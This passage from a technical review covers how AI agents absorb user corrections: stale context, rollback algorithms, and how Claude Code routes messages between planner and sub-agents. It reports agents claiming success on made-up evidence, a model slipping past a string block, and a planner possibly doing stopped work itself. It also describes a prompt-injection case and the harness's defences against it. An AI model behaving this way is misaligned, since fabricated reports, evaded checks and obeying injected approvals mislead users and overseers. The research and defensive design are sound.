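A user can also correct an agent's work by editing a file directly. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop. The agent reads a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When the user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, because its context still contains the old threshold.

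Liu and colleagues call such a reading stale if it is still in the context but rereading the file would give a different result. Their definition is about old facts, unlike the staleness measure in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, which is about old goals.

The researchers tested this with 40 questions that an agent had to answer from a set of text files. The test program changed a fact in the files before the agent started, then restored the original after the agent had read the changed passage. The researchers graded the answer against the restored version. All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when no file changed, so their errors in the other tests came from the change.

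Without any warning that a file had changed, the models answered 15 to 24 questions correctly. With a short alert, they answered 23 to 31 correctly. When they had to look at the old and new text side by side before answering, they got 31 to 38 right.

The paper's own system, Concord, records which file each passage in the context came from. When a file changes slightly, Concord updates the passage. When the change is larger, it removes the passage and makes the agent reread the file. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

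The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to check the file. With one model, GLM 5.2, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. So a user who has edited a file may do better to ask the agent to reread it than to just mention that it has changed.

Concord's perfect score comes from a narrow test with one agent, in which a program made the edits. The prototype notices only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a user's edit in an ordinary text editor. It also doesn't update summaries, plans or decisions that the agent based on the old text. If the shop agent had already written "free shipping starts at 100" in its plan, Concord would correct the file's contents in the context but not that line in the plan.

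### Old instructions in the planner's plan

In a team, an outdated plan can bring back an instruction that the user has withdrawn. Suppose the user tells sub-agent B to use net revenue, but the message never reaches the planner. If B fails to finish, the planner may start a new sub-agent to replace it. The planner writes the delegation message from its own context, which still calls for gross revenue. The new sub-agent starts with an empty history, so it would use gross revenue because that is the only instruction it has, not because it ignored the correction or copied an old action.

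There seems to be no published case of a planner reissuing an instruction that a user had withdrawn, so this explanation is inferred from how planners and sub-agents exchange information. Published work does describe the individual steps. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that may reassign a task without asking for a new plan when the first agent can't complete it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) states that existing methods for revising sub-tasks wait until a sub-agent has finished. Even if that sub-agent then reports the user's change, the planner could already have started others under the old plan.

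*Voice Agents* (2026), a review of research on systems that users speak to, notes that a clarification is useful only if it reaches the plan that depends on it. It finds limited direct evidence on the whole sequence, in which a user speaks a correction and the system makes a new plan and cancels the old operation.

Sending the correction to the planner would avoid the first problem but might not be enough. The planner's context would still contain the old plan alongside the correction, so the planner could copy the old wording or fail to apply the new rule in its next delegation message. Every sub-agent that received the message would then have the wrong instructions.

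### How long failed runs continue

Agents often keep working long after they go wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, of which 1,184 had failed. The runs combined seven models, mostly from 2025, with three harnesses. For each failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels marking the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered, and two people checked each label.

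The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at step 7, the agent passed the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery, and the rest continued without real progress.

Repeating the same approach was the main activity in 15% of failed runs, but it took up 29% of all the steps wasted after recovery was no longer possible. Trying to fix the wrong problem was more common, at 24% of runs and 39% of wasted steps. In another 28% of runs, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result, and in 15% it mainly claimed success based on made-up evidence. So an agent that appears stuck is often trying new things based on a wrong diagnosis.

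A visible error signal, such as an error message, appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. But the agent responded to at least one such signal before the point of no recovery in only 37% of failed runs, compared with 92% of successful ones. The data also shows the access-compliance gap, since the decisive error in 14.9% of failed runs was that the agent had ignored or forgotten an explicit requirement.

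Nobody corrected these agents while they worked, so "no recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover by itself. A user's message might have helped some of them recover. Still, the timing suggests that a user who waits for a visible error will often intervene several steps after the agent can no longer recover on its own.

### What the remedies cost

Gumaan compared several ways for a harness to handle failed calls by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, work freely on 24 tasks. The model always chose its most probable next token. In the table, an exact repeat is a failed action identical to an earlier failed action in the same run.

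| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the failed call and error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept them and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
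| Replaced the call and blocked it | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed step and tried again | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Removing the failed call from the context reduced repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. The description was shorter than the original call and error message, so it used no extra tokens, but it may leave out details the model needs to find its mistake. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Concord used 5–15% fewer tokens than leaving the old text in place. The bill may not fall by as much, because the provider can't reuse its computation for the text after an edited passage.

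The traces of a user's old instruction are also harder to remove than those of a failed call. A harness can easily find one tool call or the contents of one file, but after a user says "use net revenue, not gross", it would have to find every calculation, paragraph and plan that depended on gross revenue.

Restating the rule is the easiest remedy, but its results are mixed. In Gumaan's experiment, an instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 but didn't clearly reduce repetition. The short alert in Liu and colleagues' test used 3–10% more tokens than no warning and left 9 to 17 of the 40 answers wrong.

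The content of the restatement seems to matter. In one set of tasks from Dokme and colleagues, telling the agent that it had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. Explaining what the action had changed and how to undo it raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 out of 228, although only 37 of those runs also met all the other requirements. Whoever writes such a correction has to know how to repair the damage.

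Checks on the agent's actions don't rely on the agent to remember the rule. Blocking an exact string takes almost no computation, but the agent can get around the block without fixing the mistake. In one of Gumaan's runs, the model repeated the same faulty call with pieces of the error message attached. A check for gross revenue would have to recognize what an action means, as TellOnce's model-based checks do. These checks need extra model calls, and Zhou and colleagues did not give the competing systems the same computation.

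Timing also matters because a check after a tool call can't undo the call. In the sales report, only a check before C sends an email would prevent the wrong figures from going out.

A checker also needs the user's current requirements. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the beginning of each run and asked whether it was already too late for the agent to recover. The model caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. In runs where the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. A correction therefore has to reach the checker, just as it has to reach VeriMAP's tests.

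Restarting did worst in Gumaan's table because deleting the failed step gave the model exactly the same context as before, and a model that always picks its most probable token will then produce the same call. Most agents choose their words with some randomness, so a second attempt can turn out differently. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) found that an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter model solved 38.8% of a set of research questions in one attempt and 10.9 percentage points more in three. A question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so someone still has to recognize the right answer.

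Restarting with a corrected request also changes the context, which avoids the problem in Gumaan's test. It removes the old instructions too, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a restatement alone may not cancel them. But restarting loses the finished work, and the restarted agent might repeat actions such as sending emails. A less drastic option is to roll back to a point before the mistake. For example, the repair system in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) has a model choose between rolling back with advice on the fix, continuing with earlier advice, and simply continuing.

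Kansal and colleagues also tried to make lessons last beyond a single session. After a failure, their agent wrote training examples from its own mistake and used them to train a small add-on to the model's weights. This raised success on the research questions to 55.8%, 10.3 points higher than keeping the lessons in the context. Training took about a minute and a half on a data-center processor, plus the time to write the examples, and each add-on needed about 85 megabytes. The method requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models usually don't have. The agent did worse with an add-on meant for a different task than with no add-on.

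In a team, the planner needs the correction before it restarts a sub-agent, or it may send the old instruction again.

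## The Revision Absorber: how much finished work to undo

An agent corrected partway through a task can carry on from where it is, start again, or go back part of the way. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) gives a rule for how far back to go. Its algorithm, the Revision Absorber, finds the first costly action that the correction has made wrong, undoes the work from that point on, and keeps everything before it. The paper deals with one agent, and its tests use scripted corrections and simulated tools, with no real users.

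As with steering, the harness checks for a new message after every event in the run, but the Absorber cleans up earlier work before the agent continues.

### What an agent can take back

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what the agent has read, reasoned and concluded, all of which is in its context. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself, such as files, bookings and sent messages. The harness can always restore an earlier epistemic state by removing everything added to the context since then, but this doesn't undo changes to the world state.

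How much of the world state the agent can restore depends on what it has done. The paper sorts actions into four classes:

- An idempotent action (I) leaves the world as it was. Examples are reading a file and searching a database. There is nothing to undo.
- A reversible action (R) has an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- A compensable action (K) has no exact inverse, but a second action can make the result acceptable. The agent can cancel a ticket for a fee, or follow a wrong email with a correction.
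- An irreversible action (X) has no remedy, or none at a reasonable price. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

In computing, "idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, even though it changes the thermostat's state. The paper's formula expresses this meaning, but its algorithm never undoes actions classed as idempotent, so there the term has to carry the narrower meaning of "read-only".

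The line between compensable and irreversible actions depends partly on the correction. A second email can correct a wrong start time, but it can't take back a confidential price. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats all emails as irreversible. Its software holds each email until the work it belongs to is complete, and meanwhile tells the agent that the message is queued. In the paper's test, the software blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. A correction that arrived during the wait could stop a wrong email before it was sent. However, this doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to the email before it can continue.

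Zhai and colleagues define the cost of adapting to a correction as

AdaptCost = C_comp + C_waste

where C_comp is the cost of the actions that undo or make up for earlier ones, and C_waste is the cost of the steps that the agent throws away. The unit can be money, minutes or anything else that adds up. If a correction conflicts with a compensable action, C_comp is always above zero. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully meet the new request at all.

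These two results follow from the definitions of the classes, so no experiment could refute them. In practice, a better model can't unsend an email, but developers can make corrections easier by giving each booking tool a matching cancellation tool, or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

### The rule, step by step

Suppose a correction arrives after the agent has taken n actions. The Absorber then works as follows:

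1. It goes through the actions from first to last, skipping the idempotent and reversible ones. For each compensable or irreversible action, it asks a language model whether the action still fits the revised request. It stops at the first one that doesn't, at position i_bad.
2. It sets the rollback point at k* = i_bad − 1. If no action conflicts, k* = n and the agent keeps everything.
3. It goes through the actions from k* + 1 to n. It reverses each reversible action, compensates each compensable one, and calls a fallback routine for each irreversible one. The algorithm doesn't spell out what that routine does.
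4. It cuts the context back to the end of step k*. The agent makes a new plan from there, using the revised request and the state of the world after the repairs.

In this example, an agent is organizing an evening event in Leeds. The costs below are invented, and each abandoned step adds a further cost of 1.

| Step | Action | Class | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the guest list | I | 0 |
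| 2 | Search for venues in Leeds | I | 0 |
| 3 | Draft a budget | R | 1 |
| 4 | Book a venue in Leeds | K | 10 |
| 5 | Write the invitation | R | 1 |
| 6 | Send the invitations | K | 4 |
| 7 | Book a speaker | K | 6 |
| 8 | Look up trains to Leeds | I | 0 |

The user now moves the event to York. The first compensable action is the venue booking at step 4, and it conflicts with the new request, so the rollback point is step 3. Undoing steps 4 to 8 costs 10 + 1 + 4 + 6 = 21, and abandoning those five steps adds 5, for a total of 26. A full restart would also undo the budget and abandon all eight steps, for a total of 22 + 8 = 30. Rolling back to step 2 would cost 28, and rolling back to step 1 would cost 29.

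The rule saves little here because most of the total comes from undoing the venue, the invitations and the speaker, which a restart would also undo. It saves more when the first conflict comes later. Suppose the user keeps Leeds but moves the start from six o'clock to seven, and the agent has booked the venue for the whole evening. The booking still fits, so the first conflict is step 6, sending the invitations. The Absorber's total would then be 13, with 10 for undoing and 3 for the three abandoned steps. The restart's total would still be 30.

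### What the proof assumes

Zhai and colleagues prove that k* is the cheapest rollback point if three assumptions hold:

1. The steps that the agent keeps are compatible with the new request exactly when every compensable and irreversible action among them is still valid.
2. Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Rolling back further never reduces the amount of abandoned work.

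Under the first assumption, the agent has to roll back to some point before i_bad. Under the other two, rolling back further than necessary can't lower the cost, so the latest allowed point is optimal. The proof also claims that this is the only optimal point, but that would require the cost to rise with every extra step, and the assumptions allow it to stay the same. This error doesn't affect the algorithm, which needs only one optimal point.

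The second assumption fails when a supplier gives a discount for undoing several things together. For instance, a hotel might waive the fee for a room if the customer cancels the whole conference. Zhai and colleagues report that this exception doesn't arise in their benchmark.

The first assumption is harder to accept. In the start-time example, the agent keeps step 5, in which it wrote an invitation with the old time. Writing a file is reversible, so the search for conflicts skips it, and the wrong time stays in the file unless the agent notices. The search also skips what the agent has read and thought, so after the move to York, the context still contains a list of Leeds venues and a budget that may be based on Leeds prices. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with withdrawn instructions suggest that such leftovers matter.

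Zhai and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the model can redo its reasoning from the remaining context, and that the compatibility check can take relevant information into account. But the printed algorithm runs that check only on compensable and irreversible actions, so it never checks the budget or the invitation text.

The theorem also considers only repairs in which the agent undoes everything after a chosen point. The speaker booked at step 7 may be just as happy to travel to York, yet the Absorber cancels the booking at a cost of 6, and the agent has to make it again. An agent that undid only the conflicting steps would cancel the venue, discard the invitation text, write to the guests and drop the train times. The total cost would be 19 instead of 26, with 15 for compensation and 4 for abandoned steps. If the agent had booked the speaker before the venue, the Absorber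 would have kept the booking. Whether the Absorber keeps useful work therefore depends partly on the order in which the agent did it.

To keep the speaker, the agent has to know which later actions depend on the venue. Research on automated planning has long studied a related problem called plan repair, in which a program changes part of a half-finished plan instead of making a new one. Zhai and colleagues distinguish their work from this research, which assumes that the surroundings change while the goal stays fixed, because in their work the user changes the goal. Either way, the agent has to work out which parts of the plan are still good.

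### The order of undoing

The idea of compensation comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with operations that take so long that they keep other users of a database waiting. It splits such an operation, called a saga, into a sequence of smaller transactions so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database either completes the whole sequence or runs compensating transactions to amend the part it has already done.

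*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. It pairs each transaction Tᵢ with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁.

The Revision Absorber undoes actions from the rollback point forward to the latest one. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work for software designers, successive operations on the same resource need compensation in reverse order. Suppose an agent creates a folder and then saves a file in it. The Absorber would try to delete the folder while the file was still inside. The deletion would either fail or remove the file as well. If it removed the file, the next step would try to delete a file that no longer existed.

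Actions don't always have to be undone in reverse order. For example, when one of two data stores suffers more from inconsistency, Microsoft's *compensating transaction* guidance advises undoing the changes to that one first. Zhai and colleagues undo actions in forward order, but give no reason for it. Mohammadi and colleagues use a more careful rule, reverse dependency order, which compensates for an action only after compensating for everything that relied on it. In the folder example, this rule would remove the file first.

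Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and may not reverse every consequence. The venue may refuse the cancellation, or a guest may already have bought a train ticket. The Absorber's printed steps don't cover a refusal. The agent plans its next steps from the state of the world after the repairs, so the harness would at least have to report which repairs failed.

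*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) says that, to compensate, a harness must find the operation that undoes each tool call and the inputs for that operation. For a venue, these might be a cancellation request and a booking number. The booking number may appear only in the part of the context that the Absorber is about to delete, so it matters that the algorithm compensates before it cuts the context.

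### Counting the tools isn't enough

Zhai and colleagues also propose a ratio for judging, before a task begins, how hard it will be to correct. This reversibility ratio, ρ, is the share of the agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If half the tools can book, send or pay, ρ is 0.5. According to the paper, after n steps an agent will on average have taken at least (1 − ρ)n actions that carry an unavoidable penalty.

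This would be true if the agent used every tool equally often, or used the costly ones more than the rest, but the paper doesn't state that assumption. An agent with five search tools and five booking tools might search eighteen times and book twice. The formula predicts at least ten costly actions in those twenty steps, when there were only two. Even those two bookings don't need to be undone if they still fit the corrected request.

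One of the paper's runs also contradicts the formula. With ρ at 0.25, the formula predicts at least 6.75 hard-to-undo actions in nine steps, but the agent took eight idempotent or reversible steps and then one compensable step. A better forecast would use how many times, and when, the agent is likely to call each tool.

### StreamBench

To test the Absorber, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, a benchmark with three tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. Each task has 13 to 15 steps, and the first compensable action comes at step 9. The tools are simulated, so a booking only changes a record in the test program. The researchers varied ρ between 0.25 and 1 by switching the compensable and irreversible tools on or off.

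Right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the program inserts a correction that contradicts it. For example, after the agent sends a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. A language model then grades the outcome from 1 to 5 against the corrected request, using the text of the emails and the details of bookings and payments as well as the agent's report.

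The main experiment ran each of seven methods 144 times with DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 1,008 runs. The table shows the five most important methods. "Wasted steps" are actions the agent took before the correction and later discarded, and "repairs" are actions that undid or compensated for earlier ones.

| Method | Quality | Wasted steps | Repairs | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
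| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 137 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 117 |
| Add the correction and continue | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

The first row shows an agent that had the right request from the start, a comparison InterruptBench lacked. This agent scored 0.72 points higher than the Absorber, so neither the Absorber nor a restart removed the harm done by a late correction.

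A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the Absorber. The Absorber's quality score was 0.1 points lower, which could be due to chance. In a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference went from 0.27 points in favor of the restart to 0.05 points in favor of the Absorber, so restarting may still give somewhat better results.

The ratio of 14.6 comes mostly from the design of the test. The correction always contradicts the action the agent has just taken, so the Absorber has only that action to undo, while a restart also discards at least eight good steps. If the first compensable action came at step 3, the ratio would be nearer 3. The count for restarts is also unclear, because the paper reports 17 wasted steps for one example run but describes the same run as discarding nine steps from before the correction.

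The main experiment also can't reveal the faults in the printed algorithm, because it has only one action to undo. The Absorber therefore gets the same result working forward or backward, and there are no later bookings for it to cancel by mistake.

Zhai and colleagues varied the timing of the correction in a separate test that replaced the language model with a fixed program. When the correction came right after the first compensable or irreversible action, the Absorber wasted 0.49 steps on average and a restart wasted 5.33, about 11 times as many. When it came after all such actions, the averages were 2.10 and 7.67, less than four times as many. In another test with this program, the Absorber wasted about 2.7 steps over five corrections in a row, and a restart wasted about 11.

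The Absorber used 17% more tokens than a full restart, although it took slightly fewer steps. The cause is probably the long history it keeps in the context. The method that simply added the correction and continued also keeps that history, and it used as many tokens as the Absorber without making any compatibility checks. For a user who pays by the token and whose agent has only read files so far, a restart may be cheaper.

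### Is undoing better than just telling the agent?

Current products steer agents by adding the correction and continuing, so this method is the most useful comparison for a developer. The Absorber scored 0.29 points higher overall, mainly because it did better when the user imposed a new limit, such as a maximum budget of 5,000. On those corrections, it scored 2.72 and the simpler method 1.92. Its lead was between 0.14 and 0.21 points for replacements, cancellations and changes of priority. For additions, the simpler method scored slightly higher, 3.63 against 3.60. An agent that only has to invite one more department, for example, may have no reason to undo any work.

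Even this lead is uncertain, because the paper's figures don't agree with each other. In a breakdown by reversibility ratio, the simpler method scores 3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92, and the Absorber scores 3.70, 3.06, 2.84 and 2.92. The Absorber is ahead at only one of the four levels. The simpler method's overall score is reported as 2.78, which equals the lowest of its four values. That would be possible only if practically all the runs were at that level, but the paper describes the runs as balanced.

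The two methods tie at 3.70 when ρ is 1. This is expected, because without compensable or irreversible tools, the search finds no conflict and the Absorber continues. A full restart scored 3.93 at that level, possibly because it also discarded drafts and reasoning based on the old request.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wasted 1.00 steps with the Absorber and 13.57 with a restart, and GPT-4o-mini wasted 1.00 and 10.76. The Absorber saves steps regardless of the model, as expected, because a rule fixes the rollback point, but the quality scores do depend on the model. With Haiku, the Absorber scored 2.07, a restart 2.48, and ignoring the user 2.08. With GPT-4o-mini, the Absorber scored only 0.03 points higher than adding the message and continuing. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method needs an agent that can make a coherent new plan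 after a repair. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may benefit more, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Several agents with dependent work

The Absorber needs one numbered list of actions and one context to cut back, but a team has no single list or context. Suppose that in the Leeds example one sub-agent books the venue, another handles the invitations, and a third books the speaker. If the user tells only the invitations agent that the event is moving to York, that agent's list won't include the venue booking. It would write to the guests about the move, but the team would still have a venue booked in Leeds.

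The rule suits the sales report less well. Sub-agent A collected the figures, which is an idempotent action, and B used them to write paragraphs about gross revenue, which is a reversible one. If the Absorber ran on B, it would find no conflict and undo nothing. The only compensable action, the email to the first manager, is in C's history.

The team needs a record of which actions depend on which. If a harness merged the histories only by time, everything after the venue booking would count as work to undo, including the speaker, even though agents working in parallel take many unrelated steps. Chang and Geng's system keeps the record as a graph, in which each link shows that one operation depends on another under a stated condition. When an operation fails, the system follows the links to decide what to compensate. In their travel example, a failed flight booking leads the system to cancel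 the hotel and the train and then replan only the affected part of the trip.

In that design, a failed booking or check triggers the compensation, while the user gives feedback mainly before the bookings begin. In one of Chang and Geng's experiments, the plan does change because a father's flight to a family dinner lands three hours late. But the agents had to rearrange a schedule and had no real bookings to cancel, so the experiment doesn't test whether the compensation works.

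Other agents may also have used a result before its author withdraws it. Database researchers met this problem in long collaborative projects, where people have to see each other's unfinished work. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, ordinary recovery methods lead to cascading aborts in such projects, in which undoing one piece of work forces the system to undo the work built on it. In the sales report, withdrawing A's gross figures would invalidate B's paragraphs and C's email, even though B and C made no mistakes.

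Mohammadi and colleagues' software prevents some of these cascades. It makes a group of actions final only when no earlier work on the same resources is outstanding, and cancels a waiting group if the data it relied on has changed. This could stop C from sending an email based on figures that A had just replaced. However, the harness must be able to identify the resources each action uses. If a paragraph in one agent's context quotes a number from another's report, the software doesn't track that paragraph unless someone has declared it as a resource.

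Each agent would also need its own rollback point. In the Leeds example, the agent that booked the speaker could keep its whole context and would only need to be told the new city, while the agent that booked the venue would have to go back to its search. The planner would need to replace "Leeds" in its plan before it wrote another delegation message. While some agents were undoing work, others might still be adding to it, and an order to stop could reach them too late. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of coordination as an open problem.

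Developers have few rollback systems to build on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

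## Claude Code: where a message to one sub-agent goes

Before the agents in a team can undo or redo anything, they have to learn that the user has changed the task. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents how it handles messages between the user, the planner and the sub-agents, and it has different rules for the user's messages and the planner's. The documentation doesn't say how often planners pass corrections on. Anthropic changes the product every few days, so the rules below are those that applied to ordinary sub-agents on 29 November 2026.

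### The user corrects the planner

In the sales report, suppose the user types "use net revenue, not gross" at the main prompt while all three sub-agents are working.

1. The harness gives the message to the planner, which Anthropic calls the main conversation. The planner doesn't have to wait for the sub-agents before reading it, because they run in the background by default. In interactive sessions, this default dates from mid-August 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced it.
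2. The planner works out which sub-agents the change affects. The documentation mentions no step in which the harness copies the user's words to sub-agents that are already running.
3. To pass the correction on, the planner calls a tool named SendMessage with a sub-agent's name or ID and a text that the planner has written.
4. If the sub-agent has already finished, the same call can start it again with its full history. The planner could send A back for the returns and discounts in this way.

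Everything after the first step depends on the planner's judgment. It may not tell C about the change, or it may misstate what the user meant when it tells B about net revenue.

An ordinary sub-agent that starts after the correction receives it only if the planner includes it in the delegation message. A new fork inherits the planner's conversation, so it has the correction in the user's own words. A fork that was already running has only the old request.

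This makes a new fork a fairly safe way to redo work after a correction. The user can start one with /subtask, and the planner can start one without being asked. According to Anthropic, a fork also costs less than an ordinary sub-agent when the task needs the same background, because the provider can reuse its computation for the shared text. But the fork also inherits the old instruction and any work the planner did under it, which Gumaan's experiments suggest a model may copy.

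A correction that should apply to many sub-agents can go in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Most sub-agents load this file when they start, but Explore and Plan, two built-in sub-agents for searching code and planning, skip it. Anthropic advises users to ask the planner to restate any rule that these two must follow. Ordinary sub-agents don't load the planner's automatic memory, so a correction saved there still needs one of these methods to reach them.

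Users can also run several sessions in the background and watch them in a list called agent view. On 25 November 2026, this list had one row per session and no rows for sub-agents, so a reply typed there went to the session's planner. If the session was working, the reply joined its message queue, but a reply of only "/stop" ended the session at once.

### The user types to a sub-agent

The terminal also lists running sub-agents in a panel below the prompt. If the user opens B's transcript from this panel and types the correction there, it goes to B. Most built-in commands typed there still go to the main conversation. For example, /rewind would take the planner, not B, back to an earlier point, so Claude Code asks for confirmation first.

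When a user mentions a sub-agent with an @ sign at the main prompt, the whole message goes to the planner, which then writes the sub-agent's task.

B may not read the correction immediately. If it is waiting for a shell command or for a sub-agent of its own, the user can press Ctrl+Enter to make it read the message sooner. The harness then moves that work to the background, where possible, and B continues with the new message in its context. If B is writing a response, it finishes it first.

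Work that moves to the background keeps running. If B had started a script that calculates gross revenue, the script would continue after B read the correction and might later overwrite a file that B had fixed, so B would have to stop the script.

Anthropic doesn't document whether the harness copies a correction typed to a sub-agent into the planner's context. On 17 November 2026, the only automatic way for information to reach the planner from a sub-agent that Anthropic described to developers was still the sub-agent's final report. If the user asks the planner about progress before the report arrives, the planner replies that the sub-agent is still running. These facts suggest that the planner doesn't follow the sub-agent's conversation, but they don't rule out a separate notice to the planner about the user's message.

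In release notes dated 30 April 2026 or earlier, Anthropic listed a fix for a bug that hid messages the user typed to a running sub-agent from that sub-agent's transcript and attributed them to its parent, the planner. The fix concerned how messages were displayed and labeled, so it isn't evidence that the planner received a copy.

The sub-agent can also tell the planner about the correction before it finishes its task. Background sub-agents keep the SendMessage tool, and when another agent in the session has a name, the harness gives each new sub-agent a list of possible recipients that includes the planner. B could message the planner "the user wants net revenue" as soon as the correction arrives, but Anthropic doesn't describe any rule that requires this.

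By default, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to three layers below the planner. Each reports to the agent that started it. If a user typed a correction to an agent in the third layer, it would reach the planner through reports only if that agent and the two above it each included it.

A sub-agent can also save a correction for later without telling the planner. Developers can give a type of sub-agent its own memory directory, which Anthropic suggests using for preferences, project decisions and the user's corrections. If a sub-agent saved "use net revenue" there, the next sub-agent of that type would start with it in its instructions, even if the planner asked for gross revenue in its delegation message.

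### The user stops a sub-agent

Suppose the user notices that C is about to email the second manager and stops C by pressing x in the list of tasks. Claude Code records that the user stopped it. If the planner then tries to restart C by sending it a message, the harness rejects the message and tells the planner that C was cancelled.

C's row stays in the panel for 30 seconds, during which the user can open C's transcript and type a message to restart it with its history intact. The user can therefore stop a sub-agent in the middle of a step and correct it. Once the user has restarted C, the planner can again wake it with a message.

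On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a list of sub-agents that finished earlier in the session. The user can reopen one and write to it, even after a restart. The documentation guarantees access to only some of the sub-agents that have left the panel, and doesn't specify whether these sub-agents include ones the user stopped.

The refusal keeps C stopped but doesn't give the planner the reason for the stop. The planner learns of the cancellation when it tries to write to C. Its plan still includes "email the managers", and no documented rule prevents it from starting a new sub-agent with the old delegation message or sending the emails itself. The second possibility is plausible, since another change on 6 November addressed it for sub-agents that Anthropic's safeguards had stopped. The harness now tells the planner to retry with a narrower request or inform the user "instead of doing the work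 itself". That instruction doesn't cover sub-agents that the user stopped.

So a user who wants to prevent the emails should also tell the planner not to send them. When a background sub-agent needs permission for a tool call, the request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. A user who objects only to that call can press Esc there to deny it, and the sub-agent continues with the rest of its work.

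### The planner corrects or stops a sub-agent

A sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction for its task. Anthropic explicitly includes mid-task corrections in this rule. If the planner tells B that the report should use net revenue, B should follow the new instruction without asking the user to confirm it.

Such a message never counts as the user's approval. If C is waiting for permission to send an email, the planner can tell C to change the figures in it, but it can't grant the permission. Even when the user has just told the planner that the email may go out, the user still has to answer the permission request.

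The planner's message may also have to wait while a sub-agent runs a long command. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic changed SendMessage so that messages reach running background agents earlier. The harness now moves the agent's command to the background without stopping it, as it does when the user presses Ctrl+Enter. The next day's release moved every shell command in a background sub-agent to the background after three minutes. Anthropic did this to keep stored computation from expiring, but it may also shorten the wait for a correction.

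The planner uses the TaskStop tool to halt a sub-agent completely. Once the stopped sub-agent's run has ended, a new message from the planner starts it again. The sub-agent keeps its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning, so the old instruction also stays in its context. With Explore and Plan, the planner may have to start a new sub-agent instead, because these agents can finish without returning an ID that the planner could use to resume them.

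Sub-agents can also use SendMessage on each other, which can change where the results go. Suppose B has the user's correction and the address of A, which has already finished. In an interactive terminal session, if B asks A for net figures, A starts again and reports to B, and B waits for the answer before finishing its own work. But the planner still has A's first report, with gross figures, and might give those figures to C.

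### What authority a relayed correction has

When B finishes, it might end its report with "the user asked me to switch to net revenue." The harness adds a header to tell the planner that a sub-agent wrote the report, and that any instruction or claim of approval in it is the sub-agent's own wording and carries no authority from the user. The harness also delivers reports from background sub-agents in a notification labeled as an automated event, so that the planner doesn't mistake them for messages from the user.

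This protects the planner against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI in a document or web page. A sub-agent may have read many pages the user has never seen. If one of them contains "the user has approved sending the customer list to this address," the sub-agent might repeat it in its report, and without the header the planner could take it for a real approval.

The harness also scans each report for text that imitates its own messages. It inserts a backslash into any imitation so that the planner reads it as ordinary text, and in some cases adds a warning line. The scan doesn't remove any text or check whether it is malicious. Any tool call the planner makes because of a report must still pass the session's usual permission checks.

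A real correction and a forged one look the same in a report. B's sentence about net revenue is true, but an injected instruction in a spreadsheet could have produced the same words. The header doesn't forbid the planner from using the information, so the planner can accept that B's figures are net and plan accordingly, or ask the user. Anthropic doesn't explain how the planner should treat a user's correction that arrives this way, and there seems to be no published test of what the planner does.

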